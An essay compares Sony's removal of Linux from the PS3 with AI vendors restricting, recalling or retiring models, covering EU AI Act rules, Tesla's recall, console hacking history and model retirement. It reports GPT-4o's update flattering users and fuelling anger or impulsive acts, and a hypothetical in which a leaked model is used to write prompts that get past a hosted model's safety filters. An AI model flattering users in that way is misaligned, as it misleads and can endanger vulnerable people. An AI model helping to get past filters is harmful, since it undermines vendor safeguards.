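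Developers can combine these measures. In one invented example, a company raises the limit on how many prompts customers can send each hour, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. Journalists then find that a political group is using the agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for most customers but exempts pre-approved emergency services and energy companies. Several months later, after finding the people responsible and adding other safeguards, it raises the limit again.

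Another of their examples is closer to the PS3. Somebody leaks a rival company's model, and people use it to write prompts that get past the safety filters on a more capable hosted model. The hosted model's developer cannot fix the filters fast enough, so it withdraws the model from everyone. It decides against keeping access for trusted customers because attackers might break into their accounts. Sony described a similar problem when it said that other people's software had opened a hole it could not close. But the hypothetical developer restores the model after fixing the filters, while Sony never restored OtherOS.

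Under this proposal, Update 3.21 would count as a limit on capabilities for owners who installed it and a limit on users for those who refused, though this is an inference, since O'Brien and colleagues do not discuss consoles. They recommend that a developer tell customers beforehand that it may restrict the product, arrange substitutes for those who depend on it, and consider refunds or credits. Sony had a general warning in its terms and gave four days' notice, but it offered no substitute or refund.

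A company can more easily withdraw a model quickly if customers don't yet depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive posts, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it generated false information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for many businesses to build on it. They expect companies to be more reluctant when a shutdown would break thousands of customers' products, so they want contracts and backup systems in place first.

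The proposal depends on the developer keeping control of the model. O'Brien and colleagues call their measures "largely unenforceable" for open weights, since a developer cannot recall a file that people have already downloaded. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use and found that 15 rely on technology that at least one major vendor already runs. But someone who has the weights can train the model further and remove its built-in restrictions. Sony had partial control over the PS3. It could not change an owner's console without permission, but it could use access to PSN and future games to get that permission.

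### What a developer commits to in advance

The institute's researchers later wrote in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) that corrections also need thresholds, or preset conditions for acting, and continuous monitoring to show when a model has crossed one. Publishing these thresholds can help customers as well as the developer, because customers can check whether the conditions apply, and it will be harder for the company to invent a reason afterwards.

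Some AI companies have made commitments of this kind in their safety frameworks, which set out their plans for managing severe risks. Under the heading "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling" in an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic said it would withdraw a released model and replace it with a less capable one if it could not protect the model adequately, even with temporary measures.

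Anthropic has since reorganised the policy. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, no longer has a section under the old heading. Its main sections cover recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance. Anthropic can still withdraw any model it hosts, with or without a written rule, but a rule tied to a particular danger is more useful than a general report on risk to a customer trying to predict when that might happen.

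### When the law requires a restriction

Sony argued that it was allowed to remove OtherOS, and nobody suggested that the law required it to. The law does sometimes require a vendor to restrict a product. American carmakers, for example, must repair safety defects in cars they have already sold, free of charge, and the repair may remove a feature.

In early 2022, Tesla had to remove a feature from cars it had already sold. Its experimental Full Self-Driving software included a "rolling stop", introduced in October 2020, which let a car pass a stop sign at up to 5.6 miles per hour if it detected no one nearby. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, raised the feature with Tesla in January 2022. Tesla then recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the feature through a software update. It said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the rolling stop.

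Some drivers presumably liked the behaviour Tesla removed, but they had a poor claim to keep it, since traffic law requires a full stop. It also endangered pedestrians and other drivers, who had never agreed to the risk. The recall differed from Update 3.21 in two other ways. A public regulator had looked at the danger, so Tesla was not the only judge of its own case. Tesla also removed only the dangerous behaviour, without making drivers give up another feature to keep the rest of the software.

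The European Union's AI Act applies the same idea to AI. Under Article 20, a company that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. High-risk systems include ones used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system that customers already have, so a vendor can recall a system remotely. These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

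The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and it can fine a provider that does not comply. A contract would do little to help a customer keep a model that the Commission wanted off the market.

The Digital Omnibus also banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied in the EU since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A vendor whose app already had a banned capability had to remove it or leave the European market, whatever the vendor had told customers when they paid.

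These laws strongly support the claim that vendors must sometimes restrict products after sale, but they give much less support to Sony's removal of OtherOS. Lawmakers decided in advance which dangers the laws cover, and a regulator can check whether a vendor's product falls under them. A vendor that acts on its own judgement does not gain the same authority just by citing security.

### Two corrections without a court order

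On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. A few days later, the company said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which could be dangerous for people with mental health problems.

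The episode fits the argument of O'Brien and colleagues well. The update had looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The problem became obvious only with wide use. Customers lost very little from the correction, because they got back a version they had been using the week before. By contrast, OpenAI's later retirement of GPT-4o took away a model that some people wanted to keep.

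xAI's case is less flattering to the company. Around the new year, people on the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image editing there to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. The company said that limiting the tool to paying users would help it hold people accountable if they broke the law.

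This reason has some merit, since a subscriber is easier to identify. But the first restriction also turned a free feature into a paid one, and the British government objected that X had made the creation of unlawful images a premium service. The second restriction came after Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Both restrictions were voluntary in that no court had ordered them, though the company was under heavy pressure to act.

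### When the vendor judges its own reason

Sony's legal defence did not depend on the update having anything to do with hackers. It rested on the licence, the warning in the terms and the owner's click on "install", all of which would have been the same if Sony had only wanted to save money, as the owners alleged. Sony denied this, but it also told Seeborg that the owners' anti-hacking claim failed "regardless of SCEA's intent in issuing the update".

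The vendor's reason for restricting a product probably should not matter under a law about unauthorised access. But that rule is unsatisfying as a general defence of post-sale restriction, because the public case for letting vendors remove features rests on the danger they are preventing. If the reason does not matter, a vendor has the same power when there is no danger.

Sony offered some evidence that its stated reason, security, was genuine. Anthony Ventura, the first owner to sue, had written in his original complaint that it was "no coincidence" that the update came soon after Hotz's announcement, and Sony's lawyers treated this as an admission. Ventura knew the timing, but he had no way of knowing what Sony's managers had discussed. Seven months before the update, Sony had left OtherOS out of the Slim to avoid paying for more work on it. The hack may have given Sony a real reason for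 a change that also saved it money.

Sony used "security" to mean more than the safety of owners. Its 2012 filing dealt mainly with illegal copies of games. Sony published 15% to 20% of PS3 games and collected licence fees from the companies that made the others. Protecting that income was a legitimate aim, and owners benefited if it kept publishers interested in the console. But most of the direct gain went to Sony and the publishers, while the owners who used Linux bore the loss.

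An AI company can have mixed motives too. Older models use computing power that could go to newer ones, so a safety concern might give the company a convenient reason to withdraw an old model. O'Brien and colleagues worry more that a company will leave a dangerous model running because withdrawing it would cost money and send customers to less careful rivals. Both worries are reasonable, and which one applies probably depends on whether the model is making money.

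Some of O'Brien and colleagues' recommendations, though proposed for other purposes, would make it harder for a company to falsely cite safety as its reason for a restriction. A company that sets its thresholds in advance has less room to improvise, and outside reviewers can examine its evidence. Refunds would reduce the savings from removing a feature, but they would also make it more expensive to act on a real danger. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers work out these costs before release so that they do not become an obstacle later. They leave open who, besides the developer, should have the authority to order a correction.

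## The view that an advertised capability belongs to the buyer

Owners who objected to Update 3.21 argued that they had paid for a console that ran Linux and played games online, and that Sony had taken back part of what it sold them. In a statement that OSNews reproduced in March 2010, Hotz wrote that the dispute was about whether companies "have the right to take away advertised features from a product you purchased". He asked readers to imagine Apple finding a security hole in the iPhone's browser and removing web browsing instead of fixing it. The comparison makes the owners' case look stronger than it was, since nearly everyone with an iPhone used the browser and few PS3 owners used Linux. But on this view, a person who paid for a feature has the same claim to it however many others ignored it. Hotz conceded that Sony might be within its legal rights but still thought the removal was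 wrong.

Hotz also called the PS3 the only product he knew of that lost features over its life, as quoted in *No more Linux on PS3* (2010). His other examples were running PlayStation 2 games in software and playing SACDs, a high-quality audio disc format. As a commenter at OSNews pointed out, Sony had only left those two features out of newer, cheaper models. By contrast, Sony disabled OtherOS on consoles that people already owned.

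The Electronic Frontier Foundation wrote that Sony was "effectively downgrading" machines it had already sold. It accepted that owners could refuse the update, but it blamed digital rights management, the locks that control copying and playback, for how much owners lost by refusing. The owner pays for a console that contains these locks, but the locks protect the companies that sell games and films.

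The owners' lawyers turned these complaints into legal arguments in October 2010. Quadra, Rivas and Pizzirusso (2010) argued in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Opposition* that if Sony's claimed power to remove features covered Linux, it might also cover games and Blu-ray films, leaving buyers with "a $600 paperweight". Nobody expected Sony to go that far, but the lawyers argued that an advertised feature means very little if the seller can withdraw any feature at any time.

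Sony argued that it had only licensed the software. The buyers replied that their conversion claim concerned the console itself, which they undisputedly owned and which had become less useful. This is the purest form of the ownership argument, but the appeal judges never considered it.

The lawyers also argued, more modestly, that customers should get compensation for advertised features they had paid extra for, whatever Sony's reasons were. A maker could then fix a dangerous vulnerability quickly and still owe its customers money for what they lost. Amazon's partial refund to a European owner worked roughly this way, except that the retailer paid for Sony's decision.

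### Whether an optional update takes anything away

Sony's best reply was that nobody had to install the update, so an owner who refused it kept the machine as sold. Readers of Edge's article on LWN, a Linux news site, argued about this for two weeks. One of them, posting as giraffedata, pointed out that people who hack their own devices usually say they bought a box and the maker has no further say in what they do with it. Owners angry about Update 3.21 seemed to be saying nearly the opposite, that years after the sale Sony still had to make sure they could run Linux and watch the latest films.

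Another reader, dirtyepic, suggested that a product stays useful if its maker disappears, while a service needs the maker to keep doing something. The reader admitted that PSN was a service by that test and that Sony could change it, but still compared the result to buying a bicycle and having the manufacturer come round a couple of months later to ask which tyre you wanted to keep.

The test helps Sony more than dirtyepic intended. If Sony had vanished on 31 March 2010, owners would have kept Linux and the games they already had, but lost PSN and every later game that needed new firmware. An owner who refused Update 3.21 ended up in almost the same position. Refusing therefore left the console unchanged, and the owner lost only what depended on a continuing connection to Sony.

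Whether that counts as taking something away depends on what the owner had bought:

| | The buyer bought a box | The buyer bought a working combination |
|---|---|---|
| What the sale included | Whatever the console could do on its own | Linux, online play and new releases on one machine |
| What an owner lost by refusing | Nothing, since it was Sony's network that changed | The combination, which accepting would also have ended |
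| What Sony owed afterwards | To leave the machine alone | To keep the features working together for some time |
| Main weakness | Sony advertised PSN and updates as part of the console | Sony never said how long the combination would last |

The second reading better fits how Sony sold the PS3. Quadra and colleagues quoted Sony telling customers that, thanks to updates, they need not worry about the console "becoming outdated", and argued that updates were therefore part of the original bargain. If so, Sony could not easily treat later updates as an optional extra to offer on any terms. This also answers giraffedata's puzzle about why owners wanted both a box of their own and continuing support, since Sony had advertised both.

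It is harder to say how long the support had to last. Quadra and colleagues wrote that buyers expected to use the advertised functions for the life of the console, and that a jury should decide whether this was reasonable. That rule works well for Linux, which ran on the owner's own machine, but less well for PSN and new games. A console may still switch on after twenty years, and hardly anyone would expect Sony to support it for that long.

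The two sides on LWN came closest to agreeing on repairs. When another reader said that Sony would install the new firmware on any console it repaired under warranty, giraffedata replied, "Well, that's just wrong." In giraffedata's view, a maker that owed a repair should not remove a feature while doing it, and Sony should at least buy those consoles back.

A commenter at OSNews suggested letting owners run any firmware they liked, while allowing Sony to keep those consoles off PSN. Sony gave owners less freedom than that. It later sued Hotz and other researchers for publishing information about the console's security holes, as McSherry and Hofmann wrote for the EFF. An owner who wanted Linux back on an updated console would have needed that kind of information.

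### Why buyers cannot price the risk

If most of the loss came through the connection to Sony, "ownership" describes only part of the complaint. Legal scholars later described more fully what happens when a maker keeps control of a product after selling it.

*The End of Ownership* (Perzanowski and Schultz, 2016) begins with Amazon, which remotely deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindles after a dispute with a publisher. Amazon refunded the customers, but a bookseller could not legally have entered their homes to take back a printed copy. Someone who buys a printed book can keep, lend, resell or bequeath it, while an ebook buyer has only the rights the licence gives. Amazon's licence described its ebooks as "licensed, not sold".

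Another of their examples is closer to OtherOS because the seller had simply changed its plans. In 2012 the publisher Scholastic launched an ebook service for schools and promised that up to ten students could share each purchase. Two years later it switched to streaming and warned schools that they might lose access to books they had already bought. Perzanowski and Schultz describe this as turning purchases into rentals after the fact.

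Perzanowski and Schultz object to licensing mainly because it leaves buyers unsure what they are getting. People know from centuries of practice what it means to own a book. Licences differ between products and can change after the purchase, so someone who reads Amazon's terms carefully learns almost nothing about a coffee maker's. Perzanowski and Schultz do not want to abolish licensing, and they accept that many people happily give up permanence for lower prices or a wider choice, as with Netflix. They ask that customers know whether they are paying for ownership or a licence.

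Hoofnagle, Kesari and Perzanowski (2019), in *The Tethered Economy*, extend the argument to physical goods. They call a product "tethered" when it stays linked to its seller after the sale, and they think the link shifts power towards the seller. A seller relying on a contract may have to defend its rights in court, but software lets it enforce its wishes automatically, leaving the customer to sue. They compare tethered customers to people captive inside an amusement park, whereas the hybrid drivers in Judge Seeborg's earlier park analogy could decide at the gate whether to give up their batteries.

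Competition protects existing customers from a change only when the change hurts them more than switching to a rival would. Before selling a PS3, Sony had to compete with Microsoft and Nintendo for the buyer's money. Afterwards, the owner had PS3 games and friends on PSN, and could take neither to an Xbox. If being able to run Linux was worth $50 to an owner and switching consoles would have cost $400, the owner would probably have stayed with the PS3 and accepted the $50 loss.

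Buyers could protect themselves by paying less for a feature that might disappear, but only if they had some idea of how likely the maker was to remove it. Hoofnagle and colleagues see such gaps between what sellers and buyers know as a central concern of consumer law. For example, two companies might sell similar consoles for $500, one planning to support Linux for as long as the machine works and the other planning to drop it after three years. If shoppers cannot tell which company will keep supporting Linux, that company pays for years of extra work without winning any customers.

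Sony probably did not know in 2006 that it would remove OtherOS, so it may have had little to hide. That weakens any charge of dishonesty, but it does not make the risk of losing the feature easier for buyers to estimate. They had to guess whether someone would break the console's security and how Sony would respond. Sony controlled its own response, which is a good reason for it to bear at least some of the loss.

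There is also a case for letting manufacturers change devices after sale. A commenter on Techdirt's *Sony Deletes Feature On PS3's* recalled having to buy a new device to get a new feature, and asked whether free updates were worth losing an old feature now and then. Many PS3 owners would have said yes. The trade was much worse for the minority who used OtherOS, and none of them had agreed to give it up so that everyone else could get updates.

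### What happened to the research clusters

Laboratories had relied on OtherOS more than most home users had. In 2007, Gaurav Khanna, a physicist at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, proposed a cluster of 16 consoles to simulate black hole collisions. Sony donated four, the university paid for eight, and Khanna bought the last four, according to Hackaday (2014). The cluster cost about a tenth as much as a supercomputer of similar power. Sony's donation is better evidence than any advertisement that the company knew about this use and welcomed it.

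After trying out its first 336 consoles, the Air Force laboratory hired the Linux company Fixstars to supply about 1,700 more, Milian (2010) reported in *Is the Air Force's Playstation 3 supercomputer program on its last life?* six weeks after the update. The resulting Condor Cluster combined 1,760 PS3s with 168 graphics processors, though another official account, *PlayStation 3 supercomputer can read, correct input* (Graham, 2010), puts the number of consoles at 1,716. The laboratory planned to use the cluster to sharpen radar images, recognise patterns and research brain-inspired AI. It cost about $2 million, and its director estimated that equivalent computing power would normally cost 10 to 20 times as much, according to *AFRL to hold ribbon cutting for Condor supercomputer* (Littell, 2010).

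The Air Force scheduled the opening for 1 December 2010, eight months after Update 3.21. The update had not stopped the project, because the laboratory could decline to install it. In 2014 UMass Dartmouth announced that Khanna had built a cluster of 176 PS3s inside a refrigerated shipping container, and that the Air Force laboratory had given the university a large part of its own machine.

Replacing consoles was harder. Engadget's *Air Force feels afterburned as Sony clips the PS3's Linux wings* (2010) noted that machines stacked so closely tend to fail, and a repair by Sony would have ended their use for Linux. New consoles were no help either, because of the Slim. A writer for the Linux Foundation had called its launch in 2009 a big hit to low-cost supercomputing, months before Sony announced the update. The update then created a shortage of used consoles, since each PS3 that a gamer updated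 was one fewer that a laboratory could buy second-hand and run Linux on.

Frank Mueller, who built an early PS3 cluster, told the technology site HotHardware that cheap PS3 clusters had no future. He said researchers were already moving to graphics processors, so Sony may only have hastened the end. Hruska wrote in *Blunderingly, Sony Nukes PS3 Supercomputing* that Sony could easily have avoided the problem by reserving a small batch of older consoles for researchers or selling them to university staff with identification. Sony knew who these customers were, and either option would have cost it very little.

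One reader on LWN had less sympathy for the laboratories, arguing that they had been buying loss-making consoles at Sony's expense, and suggested charging a fee for installing another operating system. Another replied that the subsidy was a good reason to stop selling such consoles, which Sony had already done, but no reason to disable the ones people had. The reply seems right, since Sony had taken its loss on those machines long before. The fee would have been fairer to both sides, because researchers would have known the price before buying.

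### Retired AI models and "dispossession"

Some users of AI models now make a similar complaint. Luo and Chen Ying Claude (2026) describe ending a model as a form of "dispossession" that can disrupt people's relationships with an AI and the ways they have learned to use it. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, a study of the campaign to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o, Wu (2026) summarizes their argument that existing law and ethics do not deal adequately with these losses. Wu adds that, for someone who has built habits around a model, a newer version is not necessarily a replacement.

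PS3 owners could point to a web page on which Sony advertised Linux, but OpenAI never promised that GPT-4o would become anyone's confidant or suit a particular way of writing. Those uses developed over months of conversation. Some advocates therefore think consumer law is the wrong tool, since it compares what a company promised with what it delivered. They would rather rely on property law, arguing that users created something valuable and the company destroyed it.

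This claim describes the loss well but is difficult to turn into a right. After the model has gone, users may still have the prompts, saved conversations and habits they created. The rest of what they created is the way the model responds, which depends on weights they never possessed. A right to keep that would also oblige the vendor to go on running the model, perhaps for a small number of people. PS3 owners were asking for less, because Sony was going to run PSN anyway and they wanted it to keep accepting consoles that could run Linux.

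AI users are worse off than PS3 owners in one respect, though. A laboratory that had written programs for the PS3's Cell processor could still buy Cell servers from IBM, at a much higher price. If a vendor retires a hosted model without publishing its weights, nobody else can sell the customer the same model. Publishing the weights would come closest to giving users something they could own, but the vendor could no longer withdraw the model if it turned out to be dangerous.

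## Whether security justified the removal and whether it worked

The "security concerns" behind Update 3.21 were most likely about the exploit that George Hotz had published about two months earlier. It ran through OtherOS and broke an important part of the PS3's protection, so Sony had a real security problem. Whether the exploit justified the update depends on how close it came to doing harm and whether removing OtherOS could prevent that harm.

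### What Hotz's exploit did

Hotz announced at the end of 2009 that he was trying to break into the PS3, according to Linux Today's *PlayStation 3 hack*. He needed to run his own program on the console, and OtherOS officially let owners run any program they liked. Linux could not normally reach the memory that Sony's hypervisor protected. Hotz used a brief electrical pulse to cause a hardware error that let his program read and change that memory, including the hypervisor's own code.

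An attacker had to open the console to use this method, so nobody could use it on a stranger's machine over the internet, and it posed no danger to owners.

The exploit did not let anyone play copied games either. The security researcher Nate Lawson (2010), in *How the Playstation 3 Hypervisor Was Hacked*, explained that each game disc carried its own encryption key, which the Blu-ray drive read and passed to the hypervisor. A pirate would have needed to get those keys or take over the drive, and then defeat any extra protection in the game itself. In *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail*, a conference talk in Berlin that December, Bushing, Sven and colleagues (2010) from the hacking group fail0verflow called the exploit "kind of an academic hack" that was unreliable and needed annoying hardware. People who used it got a copy of the hypervisor but had little idea what to do with it.

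Lawson was more worried about what would come next. Threatpost's *Inside the PlayStation 3 Exploit* quotes him as saying that somebody might build the electrical part of the attack into a chip that people could fit to their consoles. He thought it more likely that someone would study the copied hypervisor, find an ordinary software bug and release an attack "for use by the masses". Hotz hoped for something similar. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hotz releases PlayStation 3 hack* reported that he published his code to "ignite the PS3 scene" and invited others to find practical uses for it.

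In March 2010 Sony faced a plausible route to piracy, with the code already public and a respected researcher predicting the next step. It was reasonable to act, but removing OtherOS did not suit this danger well. Sony could not recall the copies of the hypervisor that people had already made, and anyone who wanted to repeat Hotz's experiment could refuse the update and keep using the console offline. The update did stop attackers from using Linux to get at later versions of the firmware. That was a useful gain, but much less than Sony's phrase "a more secure system" might lead an owner to expect.

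### What happened after the update

| Date | Event | Did the attack need OtherOS? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2009 | Sony begins selling the Slim, without Linux | |
| January 2010 | Hotz publishes his exploit | Yes |
| 1 April 2010 | Sony releases Update 3.21 | |
| August 2010 | A USB device lets consoles run copied games | No |
| December 2010 | fail0verflow shows that Sony's signing keys are recoverable | No |
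| January 2011 | Hotz publishes a master key and Sony sues | No |
| May 2011 | Hobbyists release firmware that restores OtherOS | |

In August 2010, within five months of the removal, an Australian company announced PSJailbreak, a USB device that let the console run copied games and homebrew, meaning software by hobbyists. It exploited a flaw in how the console handled USB devices, and GamesIndustry.biz's *Tech focus the new PS3 hack* reports that the flaw was present up to firmware version 3.41. Owners who had installed Update 3.21 had therefore lost Linux, but their consoles could still be used to run pirated games.

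The makers of the device may have learned something from Hotz's work. If they did, Sony acted too late, because the exploit had been public since January. If they found the USB weakness by themselves, OtherOS had nothing to do with it. The update looks ineffective in either case, although nobody can say whether leaving OtherOS in place would have led to a second, easier attack.

The failure fail0verflow demonstrated in December was much worse. Sony signed PS3 software with a secret key, using a method that requires a new random number for each signature. Sony had reused the same number, which let others work out the key from existing signatures. SiliconANGLE (2011) called this "an ugly failure in basic well-documented methodology". Anyone with the key could sign a program that the console would accept as Sony's.

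Sony made this mistake in its own signing process, and it would have existed even if the PS3 had never run Linux. It was also very hard to repair because, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal*, changing the system enough to secure it would have made existing games unplayable.

Hotz then published a master key for the console, and on 11 January 2011 Sony sued him and several people it said were members of fail0verflow. The court ordered Hotz to take down the material. It also allowed Sony to impound his hard drives and seek records from PayPal, Twitter and Google, among others. Hotz argued that the San Francisco court had no authority over him because he lived in New Jersey. The two sides settled before the judge decided that point.

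Sony and Hotz announced the settlement on 11 April in a joint statement (PlayStation Blog, 2011, *Settlement in George Hotz Case*). Hotz accepted a permanent injunction but continued to deny any wrongdoing. The injunction forbids him to bypass the protection on any Sony product or distribute tools for doing so (Graft, 2011, *Sony, Hotz Settle PS3 Hacking Lawsuit*). Sony also dropped its claims against the alleged members of fail0verflow. No court decided whether the defendants had broken the law, and the keys were still on the internet.

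The following month, hobbyists released OtherOS++, modified firmware that put Linux back on the console and gave it more access than Sony ever had. One of the hackers involved said it could read and write anything in the PS3's memory, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers revive PS3 OtherOS feature*. Kotaku's *Linux unofficially returns to the PlayStation 3* noted that it worked only on consoles with older firmware, so owners who had kept up with Sony's updates again missed out.

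Kotaku also suggested that Sony's 2010 decision to remove OtherOS contributed to the April 2011 intrusion into PSN, which exposed data from about 78 million accounts. The Register reported that Sony's chief information officer, Shinji Hasejima, attributed the intrusion to a "known vulnerability" in the software running PSN's web servers but would not name the software. What is known about the cause does not show whether removing OtherOS made the intrusion more or less likely.

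### Whether the removal provoked the attacks

Sony had said it was removing OtherOS to keep hackers out, but according to fail0verflow, the removal is what led hackers to break the PS3. In January 2011 the group stated, "Our motivation was Sony's removal of Other OS", and added that it had never supported piracy, according to Softpedia's *PlayStation 3 Hackers Respond to Sony's Legal Claims*. The group was answering a lawsuit and had an obvious reason to present its motives favorably, but it did not invent this explanation for the court. It had given the same reason at the conference in December, before Sony sued.

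The theory behind the claim predates the PS3. In *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*, Michael Steil (2005) observed that three groups had attacked the first Xbox: Linux enthusiasts, hobbyists who wanted to run their own programs, and pirates. They had different goals but had to defeat the same security system, so they could share the work. Steil thought Sony's official support for Linux on the PlayStation 2 had kept the Linux enthusiasts away and delayed the hacking of that console.

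Hackers took about a month to break the Wii, about a year to break the Xbox 360, and nearly four years to break the PS3. During fail0verflow's talk, Steil suggested counting from when Sony closed the PS3 to Linux, which he dated to the launch of the Slim. Counted that way, the PS3 lasted only 12 months, the same as the Xbox 360. *Playstation 3 Hacking* (Steil, 2010) goes further and says the PS3 might never have been hacked if Sony had kept OtherOS.

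Update 3.21, which removed Linux from consoles people already had, did not prompt Hotz's exploit. He published it two months before Sony announced the update, when Sony was still assuring owners that OtherOS would stay.

In a comment under Hackaday's *PS3 hacking start-to-finish* (2010), a fail0verflow member known as marcan called the update a bad move that angered many people, but insisted that the "root cause" of the hacking was the missing Linux support on the Slim. This explanation fits the dates, since the Slim came before Hotz's exploit. It also changes the lesson about post-sale restriction, because Sony took nothing from existing owners by releasing the Slim without Linux. If marcan is right, hackers would have gone after the PS3 even if Sony had kept its promise to those owners.

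It isn't clear that the Slim motivated Hotz either. Steil thought it did, and Hotz started after its launch, but several people who commented on Steil's article disagreed. One thought Hotz attacked the PS3 because nobody had yet broken it, which would be enough reason for someone who had made his name unlocking iPhones.

Steil's comparison of consoles leaves out a 2006 attack on the Xbox 360's disc drive that allowed copied games but not homebrew. A hacker in the discussion defended the omission by saying this was a separate hack from the one that first allowed homebrew. That may be true, but leaving out attacks that served only pirates makes it look as if pirates rarely attack first. The PlayStation 2 also fits the theory poorly, because Sony supported Linux on it and Steil's table still gives piracy as the reason people hacked it.

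The attackers probably had different motives. fail0verflow said it wanted Linux, and Sony's decisions gave it a reason to spend months on the console. The company that sold PSJailbreak wanted customers, many of whom wanted free games. Steil conceded that piracy seemed to have been a key motive for the device, which was the attack that brought copied games to the PS3. A commenter on his article doubted that anyone could have developed such a product in the four months after Update 3.21.

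The Xbox One offers some support for the theory. Microsoft lets owners of retail Xbox consoles switch on a Developer Mode and run their own apps. Nobody publicly jailbroke the original Xbox One until March 2026, almost 13 years after its release, according to Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* (2026). Input's *Microsoft just secretly killed one of Xbox's best features* mentions Developer Mode as one reason people have given for the console's long resistance to hacking.

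Microsoft engineer Tony Chen, in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019), instead credited the Xbox One's design, in which a custom processor treats everything it reads from the disk, and even from memory, as untrusted. Hotz's exploit worked by interfering with the PS3's memory, so this protection could well have mattered more than Developer Mode. The attack that finally succeeded in 2026 needed two precisely timed electrical disturbances during startup.

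Removing OtherOS did not keep pirates out of the PS3, but this single case cannot establish what would have happened if Sony had left Linux alone. Comparison with the Xbox One doesn't settle the matter, because that console had both stronger security and a friendlier policy. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that closing the PS3 gave some skilled people a motive to break it that they would not otherwise have had. How much sooner they broke it as a result is unknown.

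### What Sony could have tried instead

Sony had fixed an earlier security hole without removing Linux. Some Linux users had found a way to reach the graphics chip, which the hypervisor was supposed to prevent. Sony closed the hole with a firmware update, and according to Bushing and colleagues, nothing much happened afterwards. This precedent is useful but imperfect, because the graphics hole was in software, whereas Hotz interfered with the hardware. Threatpost described his attack as "quite difficult to defend against".

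Several other measures would have taken less away from owners than Update 3.21 did. Sony has never said which of them it considered, so the difficulties listed here are inferences from how the console and the attacks worked.

| Measure | What owners would have kept | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the hypervisor | Linux, PSN and new games | Software can only partly protect against tampering with hardware |
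| Suspend OtherOS until a repair was ready | Linux, after a wait | Sony might never have found a good repair |
| Bar consoles with OtherOS from PSN only | Linux and new games | Sony would have had to maintain two versions of the firmware, and piracy could continue offline |
| Bar only consoles that someone had altered | Linux, PSN and new games for everyone else | Sony could act only after an attack, and only against consoles that went online |
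| Offer a restricted developer mode | A way to run their own programs | It would have taken time to build and might not have run Linux |

Sony used the fourth of these measures, barring altered consoles, against PSJailbreak a few months later. It fixed the USB weakness within weeks and required new firmware for PSN, which kept the hacked consoles offline and took nothing from owners who had never used the device. Sony could have tried something similar in April 2010, when Hotz's exploit was still too troublesome for most people to use. That would have been risky, because an altered console may be able to hide the alteration.

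The developer mode is easier to recommend for the next console than for one already in people's homes. According to Microsoft's *Xbox Developer Mode activation*, an Xbox in Developer Mode cannot play retail games, though the owner can switch back. OtherOS was similar in that owners had to restart the PS3 to go from Linux to games. But Microsoft limits what Developer Mode will run, while OtherOS accepted any operating system, which gave an attacker much more freedom. Sony would have found it hard to impose such limits on consoles it had already sold.

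### Four questions about a security reason

Sony's experience suggests that when a vendor restricts a product for security, customers should ask how likely the harm is, who would suffer it, whether the restriction will prevent it, and whether a milder measure would be enough.

Sony can fairly argue that an attack was likely. It predicted that somebody would break the PS3 for piracy, and somebody did within months, although not through OtherOS.

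Its answer about who would suffer is less convincing. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) summarises a Microsoft engineer's talk about the Xbox. According to the talk, PC security protects the owner from attackers, but console security protects the maker from the owner, because makers sell the hardware below cost and earn the money back on games. Microsoft wanted an attack to cost more than about ten games, or $600, so that piracy would not be worth the trouble. It did not try to make tampering impossible.

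By that standard, Hotz's exploit wasn't worth the effort for a pirate, who would have had to open the console and still couldn't have played a copied game. PSJailbreak was worth buying at about $150, the price given by commenters on Steil's article. The harm at stake was mostly lost sales, and a company mainly protecting its own revenue has a weaker claim on its customers' property than one protecting people from injury.

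The last two answers are Sony's worst. The update failed to prevent piracy, and a narrower response was at least worth trying first.

### Putting the questions to an AI vendor

An AI company may have a much stronger case than Sony did, because misuse of its product can harm people who aren't its customers. If a model helps somebody break into a hospital's computers, the victims are the hospital and its patients, who may never have used the model or agreed to its terms. No customer can accept that risk on their behalf. For the same reason, a vendor may have a legal duty to correct some AI systems, and a small chance of very serious harm could justify a restriction when a small chance of lost game sales would not.

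Customers will find the likelihood of harm harder to check for an AI capability than it was for OtherOS. Hotz published his code, so outsiders such as Lawson could judge how dangerous it was. An AI company that discovers a dangerous capability has good reason to keep the details secret, which leaves customers to trust the company or rely on outside testers. That secrecy would also make it easier for a company to cite security when its real reason for the restriction was cost.

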